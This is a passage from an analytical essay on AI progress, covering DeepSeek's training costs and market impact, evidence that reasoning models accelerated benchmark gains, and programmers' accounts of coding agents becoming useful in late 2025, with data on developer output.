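GPUs are the chips used to train AI models. DeepSeek used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 GPUs, a version made to comply with US export rules, and assumed a rental price of \$2 an hour for each.

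Some people suspected DeepSeek of hiding the true amount of computation. Erdil checked it from the model's design. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. With 14.8 trillion tokens of training text, that comes to

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations.}$$

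At full theoretical speed, the 2,048 chips would have finished the training run in about 12 days. DeepSeek reported about 55, which means the chips ran at 23% of capacity. Erdil considered that unimpressive and concluded that the run was, if anything, expensive for a model of this design. A separate calculation in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicted 2.5 million GPU hours, close to the reported 2.8 million, so DeepSeek seems to have reported the figure honestly.

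The figure also leaves out earlier research and trial runs, as DeepSeek warns in its own report. It excludes staff and, because it assumes rented chips, the cost of buying a cluster. Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over \$500 million on hardware during its history. That is an outside estimate, and DeepSeek shared its chips with the hedge fund, which also used them for trading. But figures of this kind normally leave out most research costs. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a minority of research computing costs at all three AI companies it examined.

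Observers mistakenly compared the cost of DeepSeek's final training run with other companies' whole budgets. Patel and colleagues put the training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the tens of millions of dollars, which is a fairer comparison and leaves a much smaller gap. Some gap was to be expected, because they cite estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of four each year. At that rate, V3 should have needed less than half as much computation as GPT-4o, a model seven months older that it outperformed. They still credit DeepSeek with reaching that combination of cost and ability first.

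The headline figure didn't include the training that turned V3 into R1. Erdil estimated that this training cost about \$1 million, give or take a factor of two or more. DeepSeek later reported a cost of \$294,000 in documents published with the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Adding either amount to the headline figure gives a total near \$6 million.

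### The market reaction and what followed

On 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell about 17%, wiping nearly \$600 billion off its market value. This was the largest one-day loss for any US company up to then. A news report carried by OODA Loop attributed the wider sell-off in technology shares to fears that cheap models threatened leading AI companies, including Nvidia. The concern was that AI companies would buy fewer chips if a good model needed far fewer of them.

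More efficient models reduce demand for chips only if use grows more slowly than efficiency. If each answer takes a tenth of the computation and people ask for twenty times as many, demand doubles. Developers can also spend their savings on training larger models. Patel and colleagues saw early signs of growing demand within days of the crash, when rental prices for Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips were rising.

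The fall in spending that investors had feared after DeepSeek hadn't happened by mid-2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that capital spending by hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, had quadrupled since GPT-4's release, in line with Epoch's earlier projection. It also estimated that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Spending might have grown even faster without DeepSeek.

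Open models haven't closed the gap either. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open model available and finds the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. From January to late May 2026, the average gap was four months, or 8 index points. Its earlier estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months and about 7 points.

The method favours open models because it counts them as level with closed ones if they win in only 5% of resampled datasets. Requiring an open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's widens the 2026 gap to six months. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers focus more on the public ones, and closed companies sometimes hold back their best models. More specialised tests show longer delays. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to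 seven months in cybersecurity and about seven in judging photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Interconnects objects that the index tests models in simple standard setups rather than in the harnesses developers train them for, so it may misjudge the gap for coding agents.

R1 itself was unusually close to the frontier. It scored higher than any model released before o1, which came out 34 days earlier, so even by the stricter rule it was only about five weeks behind. The later figures suggest that the gap then widened.

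R1 mattered to the public and the stock market because it drew attention to DeepSeek. V3's cost had been public since December, but investors reacted only after R1 made DeepSeek famous. There is little evidence that R1 crossed a threshold in what models could be used for. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, and that only later open models, such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do much of the coding that customers pay Anthropic for. "Nobody" is surely too strong, since R1 was downloaded 10.9 million times, though downloads don't show what people did with it.

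The best argument that R1 was a turning point in ability is that it helped open models keep up with closed ones. The leading closed models began improving faster in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and open models stayed three or four months behind only because their progress sped up nearly as much. R1's published method, free weights and reasoning that other developers could copy must have helped. But Google had already built a reasoning model without DeepSeek's instructions, and Patel and colleagues thought the early gains from this kind of training were cheap and quick to obtain. Other open developers would probably have worked out the method themselves, so R1 may have saved them some months rather than set their long-run pace.

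## Did reasoning models speed up progress from 2024?

AI progress sped up in 2024 on most of the measures that go back far enough to tell. Estimates of the new pace range from about 1.4 to 3 times the old one. It is less clear that reasoning models caused the speedup. Developers changed several things about training within a few months, and some models were ahead of the old trend before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024.

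### A trend line with one bend

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in its own index, using scores for 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted its trend to the 17 scores that set a new record.

Epoch fitted two straight lines that had to meet, so the trend could change slope but not jump. It tried 5,000 dates for the change, found the best pair of lines for each, and chose the date with the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before then and 15.5 points a year afterwards, 1.85 times as fast.

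A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has two extra numbers to adjust. Epoch therefore compared them using AIC and BIC, standard scores that penalise extra numbers, and the bend scored better on both. On BIC, the stricter of the two here, the odds were 5.7 to 1 in favour of the bend, enough to raise someone's estimate of the chance of a bend from 50% to about 85%. This is decent evidence, but 17 data points are too few to be conclusive.

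Epoch also repeated the analysis on thousands of random resamples of its data. The bent line scored better in 90% of them on AIC and about 80% on BIC. In the middle 90% of resamples, the old pace was between 6 and 11 points a year and the new one between 13 and 18, a speed-up of 1.3 to 3.1 times. The date of the bend ranged from March 2023 to August 2024, so the speed-up is much better established than its timing. Epoch warned that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, but leaving them out didn't change the conclusions much.

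Epoch found a similar bend in METR's time horizons, though it was smaller and later: a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

### Testing curves by prediction

A gradual acceleration would also fit the data better than a straight line, but Epoch's first analysis did not test for one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight curves, listed here from the slowest implied growth to the fastest. In the formulas, $y$ is the score, $t$ is time in years, and the other letters are numbers adjusted to fit the data.

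| Curve | Form | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | $a + bt$ | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | A jump, a change of pace, or both |
| Line with an optional bend | Up to two joined segments | One change of pace, if the data justify it |
| Log-augmented line | $a + t(b + c \ln t)$ | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | Pace rises by the same amount each year |
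| Power law | $a + b(t + t_0)^p$, with $p > 1$ | Gradual acceleration, with strength set by $p$ |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | Pace rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | Score becomes infinite at a fixed date |

Epoch tried these on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematical ability that it built from several tests, and an index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. It judged the curves by how well they predicted models they had not been fitted to. The method, expanding-window cross-validation, works like this:

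1. Epoch takes the scores up to a starting date, which for the ECI is June 2024, and fits every curve to them.
2. It uses each curve to predict the scores of the next six months and measures the errors. It squares them before averaging, so one big miss counts for more than several small ones.
3. It adds the next release to the data, refits the curves and makes new predictions.
4. It continues until it runs out of later releases, then averages each curve's errors.

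This is a harder test than the one in the first analysis, because a flexible curve can fit past scores closely and still predict badly. Epoch chose six-month forecasts as its main test in advance, and also tried shorter and longer ones, up to a year. Its broad conclusions held across four ways of preparing the data. One of these filled in the days between releases so that a burst of new models would not look like faster progress.

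On the ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index, fitting separate trend lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models performed best overall. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. By this account, 2024 brought both a jump in capabilities and faster progress.

Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures. Epoch checked how close the results were by leaving out one observation at a time, or a tenth of the data in the daily versions, and seeing whether a different curve predicted best. It concluded that progress had accelerated but that it couldn't determine a precise growth rate. The reasoning split also had an advantage over the other curves because Epoch sorted the models into two groups in 2026, after seeing how well reasoning models had done, so a forecaster in June 2024 could not have drawn the second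 line.

WeirdML V2 was the exception. Its scores showed no sign of acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. Epoch suggests that developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on conditions as restricted as WeirdML's, where models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch may also have missed a real acceleration, because it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

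Later releases also suggest a lasting speed-up rather than a one-time jump. In data up to September 2026, Epoch AI found that the ECI record had risen in a straight line at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. This steady rise gives little sign that the pace changed again after October 2025.

### How big was the jump?

A later edition of Epoch AI's scores puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.0 in June 2024 and o1-preview at 135.9 just 84 days later. At the old pace of 8 points a year, the record would have risen by 1.8 points in that time. The rest of the gain, about 4 points, is the jump:

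$$\frac{5.9 - 8 \times \tfrac{84}{365}}{8} \approx 0.5 \text{ years.}$$

So o1-preview arrived about six months early, far short of AI Impacts' ten-year bar, which at this pace would be 80 points.

The estimate is sensitive to o1-preview's exact score and to the model used as the starting point. In Epoch's December 2025 edition, o1-preview scored 135.2, with an interval from about 130 to 140. Measured from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that interval runs from slightly behind the old trend to a year ahead of it. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a non-reasoning model that Google had released in May, scored 132.3 in the same edition. Measured from Gemini 1.5 Pro, o1-preview was only about three weeks ahead of the trend.

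The full version of o1, released in December 2024, was a bigger advance on the index. It scored 142.7 in the later data, nearly 7 points above o1-preview, which had come out 96 days earlier. The record had risen about 13 points in the six months since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, putting it roughly 13 months ahead of its earlier trend. Progress then remained faster than before. In the December 2025 edition, the record rose from o1's 142.3 to Gemini 3 Pro's 154.0 in eleven months, a rate of almost 13 points a year.

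METR's original measurements show no jump at o1-preview. Epoch lists time horizons of 18.7 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 22.2 minutes for o1-preview. Doubling every seven months from the first figure would have given nearly 25 minutes by o1-preview's release. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, then reached about 30 minutes. The uncertainty in each figure is larger than these gaps, but the time horizons show little sign of a dramatic leap in September 2024.

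### METR's doubling times

The case for acceleration on METR's measure comes from comparing trends with different starting dates. METR (2026) published these doubling times in January, when it introduced its current task suite:

| Trend starts in | Old suite, 170 tasks | New suite, 228 tasks | Yearly growth on the new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9 times |
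| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17 times |

METR did not retest models from before 2023, so the new suite's trend from 2019 uses the old estimates for those models. Trends that start later are faster on both suites, which is consistent with progress having sped up. But they are based on fewer models, and METR gave no uncertainty interval for the trends from 2024.

METR's change of tasks alone shortened its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, though the models were mostly the same. With the new tasks, the estimated time horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Lower estimates for early models and higher ones for late models both make growth look faster. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. It had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours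 or more, and estimated the rest.

The modelling mistake that METR corrected in March had exaggerated growth. METR's software had penalised steep success curves, which METR said tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. But even a 20% cut, the largest to any recent horizon, has only a small effect on a fast trend. Between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4.5, horizons doubled about seven times, or once every 89 days. Taking 20% off the last horizon removes a third of one doubling, which lengthens the doubling time to about 93 days.

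Poleg's dashboard *Old/New*, which tracks METR's results up to April 2026, gives fitted doubling times of about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023. These are close to the January figures, so the recent trend is still faster than the long-run trend after the correction.

A better test is to compare the trend METR published in March 2025 with the results of later models. In January 2026, METR noted that time horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since its paper. The published trend, a doubling every seven months, would have produced growth of about 2.4 times, so the later models supported the paper's hints of a faster trend.

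Errors in the newest measurements could have produced this result. The longest tasks in METR's suite are probably shorter than METR estimates, because the largest values in a set of noisy estimates tend to be too high. That would inflate the horizons of the strongest models most. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR tried correcting for this noise and also removed the public tasks. With both changes, several ways of fitting the curve gave a 50% horizon of 5 to 6 hours instead of 12.

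GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes in March 2023 on the new suite. Doubling every 196 days from there would have given a horizon of about two and a half hours by February 2026, or just under four hours if we start from the old suite's estimate of 5.4 minutes. Opus 4.6's horizon is longer than both projections even after the cuts, though METR considers the correction for noise very uncertain.

### Was reasoning the cause?

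The timing in Epoch's first analysis fits poorly with the view that reasoning models sped up progress. Its best estimate is that the speedup began five months before o1-preview came out, and even the latest date in its 90% interval, 19 August 2024, is before that release.

The rule that the two lines must meet could explain the early date. Suppose the ECI record rose by 6 points a year until September 2024, jumped by $J$ points, and then rose by 14 points a year. Extended backwards, the steep line crosses the shallow one

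$$\frac{J}{14 - 6} \text{ years}$$

before the jump. For a jump of 4 points, that is half a year, which puts the crossing in March 2024. A method that can draw a bend but not a jump would therefore tend to date the change to the spring even if nothing had happened until September. Epoch's second analysis allowed a jump, and the reasoning split did well in it.

But reasoning models don't account for all the early progress. In the December 2025 edition of the index, Gemini 1.5 Pro was already ahead of the old trend. It scored 5.8 points more than Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic had released 85 days earlier, and that gain was about as large as o1-preview's. However, Gemini 1.5 Pro's result is only one score, with an interval of about 125 to 134. On METR's measure, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet also had a longer time horizon than o1-preview.

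Models that answered directly also kept improving quickly after 2024. In July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2 Instruct, four months before its reasoning version, Kimi K2 Thinking. Kimi K2 Instruct scored 140.4 on the index, about 10 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a little over a year earlier. That is faster than the 6 points a year Epoch found for non-reasoning models, though slower than the pace of the reasoning models. Reasoning models may still have contributed to this gain, because developers can train an ordinary model on the output of a reasoning one.

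Epoch is careful about the cause, noting that three related changes happened within a few months. Developers gave models more computation to use when answering, relied more on reinforcement learning after the initial training, and trained models to write out their reasoning. Comparing models from before and after September 2024 can't separate the effects of these changes. That would require models that differ in only one of the three, such as a pair with the same reinforcement learning but different amounts of computation per answer.

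Of the three, heavier reinforcement learning seems to fit the pattern best. Developers could have used it on code before they released a model that wrote long chains of reasoning, which would explain some of the early gains. It would also explain why the acceleration is clearest in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reward correct ones. This is an inference from timing and subject matter, not an experimental result. More computation per answer probably contributed too, since reinforcement learning teaches a model to use it.

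Epoch also warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR has found exponential growth in time horizons in other domains, but steady exponential growth would not show that the pace changed in 2024. The claim that reasoning models made AI improve faster is therefore better supported for code and mathematics than for AI work in general.

### Could the scale be bending instead?

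Lewis's objection that AI ability has no true unit is a serious problem for any claim about acceleration. On the ECI, the distance between two models depends on Epoch AI's assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped logistic curve, differing only in position and steepness.

Making every interval on the scale below 127, roughly the record in April 2024, 1.85 times as wide would raise the old pace to about 15 points a year and remove the bend, without changing any model's rank. That scale would be odd because it would put a kink in every benchmark's curve at 127. But the logistic curve is also a convention, and nobody has shown that equal steps along it are equal steps in ability.

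METR's data shows the same acceleration, and it measures tasks by how long they take people. This would be stronger evidence if the two measures had unrelated flaws, but both may favour the skills reasoning models are best at. Many of the newer benchmarks in the ECI test mathematics, coding and long chains of reasoning. If the index has shifted towards these skills, reasoning models' scores will overstate how much they have improved at everything else.

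METR's suite has a similar shift. It combines 66 very short tasks with 162 others, most of them longer, from the HCAST and RE-Bench collections. As with the 50-step job, a small gain in reliability can raise a model's success rate much more on long tasks than on short ones. Steady improvement could therefore look like acceleration as models moved from the short tasks to the long ones. WeirdML V2, a single benchmark that doesn't combine separate sets of tasks in this way, showed no acceleration.

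Some evidence suggests that one curve doesn't suit both short and long tasks. METR took Claude Opus 4.6's results and counted every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This should have raised the model's 50% horizon or left it unchanged, but the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because removing the failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper.

Two checks count against this explanation for the acceleration METR measured. If long tasks made progress look much faster, growth measured on them alone should have been well above the overall trend. But in an early version of its paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR found that without the short tasks, growth from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate for 2019 to 2025. METR later found that leaving out the short tasks changed time horizons by less than 10%. Neither difference is large enough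 to shorten the doubling time from seven months to three or four.

Nguyen and Fithian's refit suggests a different distortion, in which going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is unusually easy. Leading models passed through most of that range in 2024, so the distortion could account for some of that year's acceleration. Growth should then have slowed once models left that range, but it slowed little, if at all. On METR's January figures, the horizon doubled about every 117 days as it rose from 3.6 minutes in November 2023 to 60 minutes in February 2025. It then doubled about every 113 days as it rose to 320 minutes in November 2025, or about every 130 days if the later correction lowered the last figure by the full 20%.

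The objection applies more strongly to the ECI's speed-up, because the index's mix of benchmarks has changed and there is no equivalent check on a fixed set of questions. That change may account for some of the near-doubling in the index's pace. Epoch says its work is limited mainly by the shortage of benchmarks that cover a long enough range of models, and it would particularly like to add some from outside programming and mathematics.

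## Why do programmers date a change to late 2025?

Between November 2025 and January 2026, many experienced programmers stopped typing most of their own code and began handing whole tasks to coding agents. They mostly credit two models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November) and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (11 December). Broad measures of AI ability show nothing unusual in those weeks. The most likely explanation is that ordinary progress made agents reliable enough for tasks they used to fail at, and the Christmas break gave programmers time to discover this.

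### GPT-5's cool reception

Only a few months earlier, a common complaint had been that progress was slowing. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, almost 29 months after GPT-4. The name led people to expect as big an improvement as GPT-4 had been, and Sam Altman encouraged this expectation by comparing a chat with GPT-5 to talking to an expert with a PhD. The launch went badly. ChatGPT now chose automatically between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, and Altman said a fault in this switch had made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent on its first day. OpenAI also removed GPT-4o, an older model whose friendly manner many users liked, but restored it for paying customers within days.

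GPT-5 was a bigger advance on GPT-4 than this reception suggests. It scores 24 points above GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, more than three times GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5. But people who followed AI had already seen most of that gain in earlier models. OpenAI's o1 alone had achieved about two-thirds of it by December 2024, and o3, another reasoning model, had followed in April 2025.

GPT-5 was close to the trend set by the models just before it. Epoch measured a pace of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. At that pace, the record would have reached GPT-5's score about a month before its release if we start from o1, or two months after it if we start from o1-preview.

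METR's time horizons show a similar pattern. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and doubling every 89 days from there would give about 216 minutes by GPT-5's release. METR measured 214. The close match is partly expected, because METR included GPT-5 in the data it used to fit the 89-day trend. Still, the older trend of doubling every seven months would have given only about 100 minutes, so GPT-5's result does not suggest a slowdown.

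### What programmers noticed

The sharpest reversal came from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that agents "just don't work". He thought they lacked a functioning memory, couldn't reliably handle complex computer tasks and would take a decade to get right. He was still writing about 80% of his code by hand in November, but in December agents were writing about 80% of it, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. He called this the biggest change to how he worked in about two decades of programming.

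By February Karpathy had made a stronger claim, reposted by Willison (2026), that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". This can't be literally true, since he had trusted agents with a fifth of his own coding in November. His reasons were that the new models wrote better code, stayed coherent for longer and kept going on large tasks. In one case, he described a video-analysis dashboard in plain English, and an agent built it in 30 minutes, solving problems along the way. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* reports his estimate that the same job would have taken a weekend three months earlier.

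Others noticed that they had to correct the agent less. Peter Steinberger, an experienced developer, was amazed in May 2025 when some prompts produced code that worked straight away. By the end of the year he expected it, and he called the step from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 "massive", according to LeadDev's *Why GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 are a leap forward for coding* (2026). In the same article, Willison was more impressed that agents could now call other tools for hours without getting worse. He said they still made things up, but he could easily get them to fix their own errors.

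In *When AI writes almost all code, what happens to software engineering?*, Orosz (2026), who writes a newsletter for software engineers, described trying Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on features he had put off for months. He deployed a few hundred lines of code by giving instructions, reviewing the results, running the tests and giving more instructions, sometimes from his phone while travelling. He acknowledged that the work was low-risk and that automated tests covered the important logic.

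Max Woolf's account is useful because he is a data scientist who had publicly doubted coding agents, calling them unpredictable, expensive and overhyped. He began by asking Opus 4.5 for a script to collect data about YouTube videos, and ended up trying to rewrite scikit-learn, a standard machine-learning library, in the programming language Rust. Woolf believed the new models were "an order of magnitude better" than those from a few months earlier but complained, in a passage Willison quotes, that nobody could say so without sounding like a promoter. Willison also cites Chris Ashworth, who makes software for theatres and had found AI useless for two years. Ashworth used it to build a polished lighting-design application in a few days, though he could never have justified building it by hand for an audience of three people.

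Some programmers still reported problems with agents. *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*, a user's report from February 2026, describes agents that kept producing hacks where a principled solution was available. Asked to classify words in mathematical text as variables, theorems or definitions, the agent used simple pattern matching. It recognised that this wasn't enough, but added more rules of thumb instead of changing its approach. Karpathy similarly complained that models made subtle conceptual errors, built on wrong assumptions without checking them, and sometimes wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu reports using AI heavily since November and still seeing agents do things that would get a human fired on the spot.

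These complaints are compatible with the enthusiasm. An agent that makes serious mistakes can still be worth using if the user can find and fix them easily. Agents will become worth using sooner for people who already have good tests, or who are building something small and new, than for people whose code has to be correct and easy to maintain for years.

### Which month, and which model?

These accounts are less precise about dates than the phrase "November inflection" suggests. In January, Willison named GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 as the November models that had crossed the threshold, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5.2 until 11 December. The introduction to his later collection of posts instead names GPT-5.1, which did come out in November. In *November Inflection* (2026), Fowler, a well-known writer on software design, also dates GPT-5.2 to November. He quotes Willison's January note, so he probably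 took the date from it.

These observers read each other, as their shared error suggests. Orosz quotes Karpathy and Willison, LeadDev quotes Orosz and Willison, and Fowler quotes Willison. Twenty programmers who name the same month may therefore have made far fewer than twenty independent observations. Some of the observers also work for companies that sell AI coding tools. Orosz raises this concern and responds by citing developers without such ties, including David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails.

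Willison didn't notice a leap when he first used Opus 4.5. Anthropic gave him access the weekend before its release, and in two days the model did most of the work on a new version of his database tool, changing 39 files. When his access ran out with some jobs unfinished, he went back to Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, and kept working at the same pace. He wrote in his launch-day post, *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025), that he couldn't confidently identify a meaningful difference between the two models.

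Willison's experience counts against the idea that Opus 4.5 was obviously far better than Sonnet 4.5 at everyday programming. It doesn't rule out a threshold on harder tasks, because a task the old model can already do won't show what the new one adds. Willison suspected this was the problem, and blamed himself for not keeping a list of tasks slightly too hard for existing models. In December he used GPT-5.2 for a more ambitious task, translating a whole web-page parser from Python to JavaScript, and finished in four and a half hours.

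Some programmers had changed their habits much earlier. Ronacher (2025), in *A Year Of Vibes*, dates his change to about June 2025, when he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, almost entirely hands-off. Adoption data fit this earlier date. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and found that Claude Code began gaining users quickly around the release of Claude Opus 4 in late May 2025. The weekly number of new users of Codex, OpenAI's agent, jumped in early June, when OpenAI gave it internet access. It then stayed roughly level for the rest of the year, with no other lasting surge after the release of GPT-5 or GPT-5.1.

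These counts record when someone first used an agent, not how much work they gave it. A programmer could have adopted Claude Code in June, used it for small repairs and handed over whole features only in December. We need logs of output to date that second step, and the public ones are mostly anecdotal. Willison points to the GitHub record of Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, who contributed a little code in most months from June to November and a lot more from December to February. This is one unusual person's record, but it doesn't depend on his memory.

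### Model, harness or holiday?

Woolf's account can't show how much of the improvement he saw came from the new model, because he also changed how he worked when he switched. He hadn't found Sonnet 4.5 helpful for his data work. When he tried Opus 4.5, he first had it draft a long file of standing instructions for itself and added some rules of his own. He also read up on how to give agents tasks and wrote much more detailed requests. He thought the instruction file might be the main difference between people who get good results and people who don't.

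Several observations suggest that the models themselves improved. Programmers using Anthropic's tools and programmers using OpenAI's reported similar changes within weeks of each other, which an update to either company's harness couldn't explain. Steinberger also noticed a large difference between two versions of OpenAI's model released a month apart. Willison attributed the improvement to reinforcement learning on code, and didn't think the companies had recently trained much larger models from scratch. He was guessing as an informed outsider, but his explanation fits the evidence that progress since 2024 has been fastest where answers are easy to check.

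The harness mattered as well. Fowler credits Opus 4.5 "coupled with" Claude Code, and Liz Fong-Jones of the software company Honeycomb told LeadDev that people had better tools and had learned to use the models more effectively. The effects of the model and the harness are hard to separate. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long coding job soon fills it. Claude Code already handled this by summarising the earlier part of the session and carrying on, a step called compaction. OpenAI went further with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released on 19 November, by training the model to work across several context windows. An older model in the new harness might not benefit as much, because it would not have been trained to work from such summaries.

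Price may also have played a part. Anthropic charged \$5 per million input tokens and \$25 per million output tokens for Opus 4.5, a third of the previous Opus price. Some programmers who praised it may have been comparing Anthropic's best model with the cheaper ones they had been using. The price cut can't explain the praise for GPT-5.2, though.

Orosz, Fowler and Willison all say that the holiday break then let people try agents on projects they had no time for at work. This helps explain the timing, but not why people were so impressed. Programmers also had a break at Christmas 2024, when o1 and the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet were available, but no comparable wave of them stopped writing code by hand. Without the 2025 break, programmers would probably still have discovered what agents could do, but more slowly, during 2026.

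### What the charts show

In METR's January figures, time horizons grew 50% in 109 days, from 214 minutes for GPT-5 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5. At that rate they would double every 188 days, which is close to the average since 2019 but much slower than the 89-day doubling METR found for the period since 2024. On METR's older task suite, they grew from 137 minutes to 289, which is a doubling every 101 days, compared with every 109 days in the recent trend. Growth between the two models was therefore much slower than the recent trend on the newer suite and slightly faster on the older one.

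The uncertainty is large. On the older suite, METR's 95% interval ran from about 1 hour to 4 hours 25 minutes for GPT-5, and from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours for Opus 4.5. Because both models attempted the same tasks, the difference between them is more certain than the overlapping intervals suggest, but the intervals are still too wide to rule out a real jump.

Epoch's index also shows steady progress. Google's Gemini 3 Pro set a record of 154.0 on 18 November, four points above GPT-5, which came out 103 days earlier. That is a rate of 14 points a year, which has been the pace since the first reasoning models. Programmers rarely name Gemini 3 Pro as the model that changed their work, which suggests that they noticed something other than general ability as the index measures it.

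Programming benchmarks show different amounts of progress in late 2025. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real problems in existing software, AI companies reported 77.2% for Sonnet 4.5, 76.2% for Gemini 3 Pro and 77.9% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work on a computer's command line, the same models scored 42.8%, 54.2% and 58.1%. The first set of scores alone would suggest that coding ability had hardly changed since September, but the second suggests that models were improving quickly at jobs that require using other programs.

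A normal gain can be enough to change what people delegate. Suppose a model's 80% time horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, roughly as METR's early data suggested. GPT-5 would then have an estimated 47% chance of completing a four-hour job, and Opus 4.5 a 57% chance. A programmer who breaks even at 50%, as in the delegation example, would find the job worth delegating to Opus 4.5 but not to GPT-5.

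But a gain of ten percentage points is much smaller than a change from "didn't work" to "works". People had skipped some models, which probably explains part of the difference. METR's tasks may also miss some of the improvement, because METR records whether the final result passes a check, while a user also cares whether the agent followed her intentions, left readable code and responded sensibly when she pointed out a mistake. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 could have improved more on these qualities than on passing the check. Willison's remark that errors had become trivial to fix supports this, though nobody has measured it across the two generations.

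### Did programmers produce more?

If agents had begun to work in late 2025, companies should have produced more software. The most detailed company study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), covers 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for others to check before adding it to the product.

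The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. This increase also reflects other changes at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they first used Cursor or Claude Code, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose use of AI had stayed the same in those months. Their preferred estimate is that AI had raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. About 12% came as soon as the developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use.

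The size of the effect is uncertain. The figure of 1.46 applies to the heavy usage of April 2026. The average gain over all the months after adoption was about 22%, and two stricter methods gave 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues think the stricter methods understate the gain, because they attribute the company's steep rise in early 2026 to general changes over time instead of to AI. Developers also chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so some may have used AI more because they had more work to do.

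The company's records partly support the late-2025 date. The share of pull requests it attributes to AI rose most steeply after the release of Opus 4.5 and eventually reached about 90%. But He and colleagues couldn't reliably measure how much each new model had added to output. When they tested their method on an invented model release in August 2025, the invented release appeared to raise output as much as the real ones did. Usage was growing so fast throughout the company that almost any date would have looked like a turning point. The logs also didn't record which model a developer had used.

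Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only about 12% in older ones, an effect too uncertain to distinguish from zero. This gap may explain some of the disagreement among programmers. Orosz, Woolf and Ashworth tried agents mostly on their own projects, many of them new. Someone maintaining a large program from 2012 could use the same model in the same month and see little benefit. The newer repositories also used more modern programming languages and tools, so age may not fully explain the gap.

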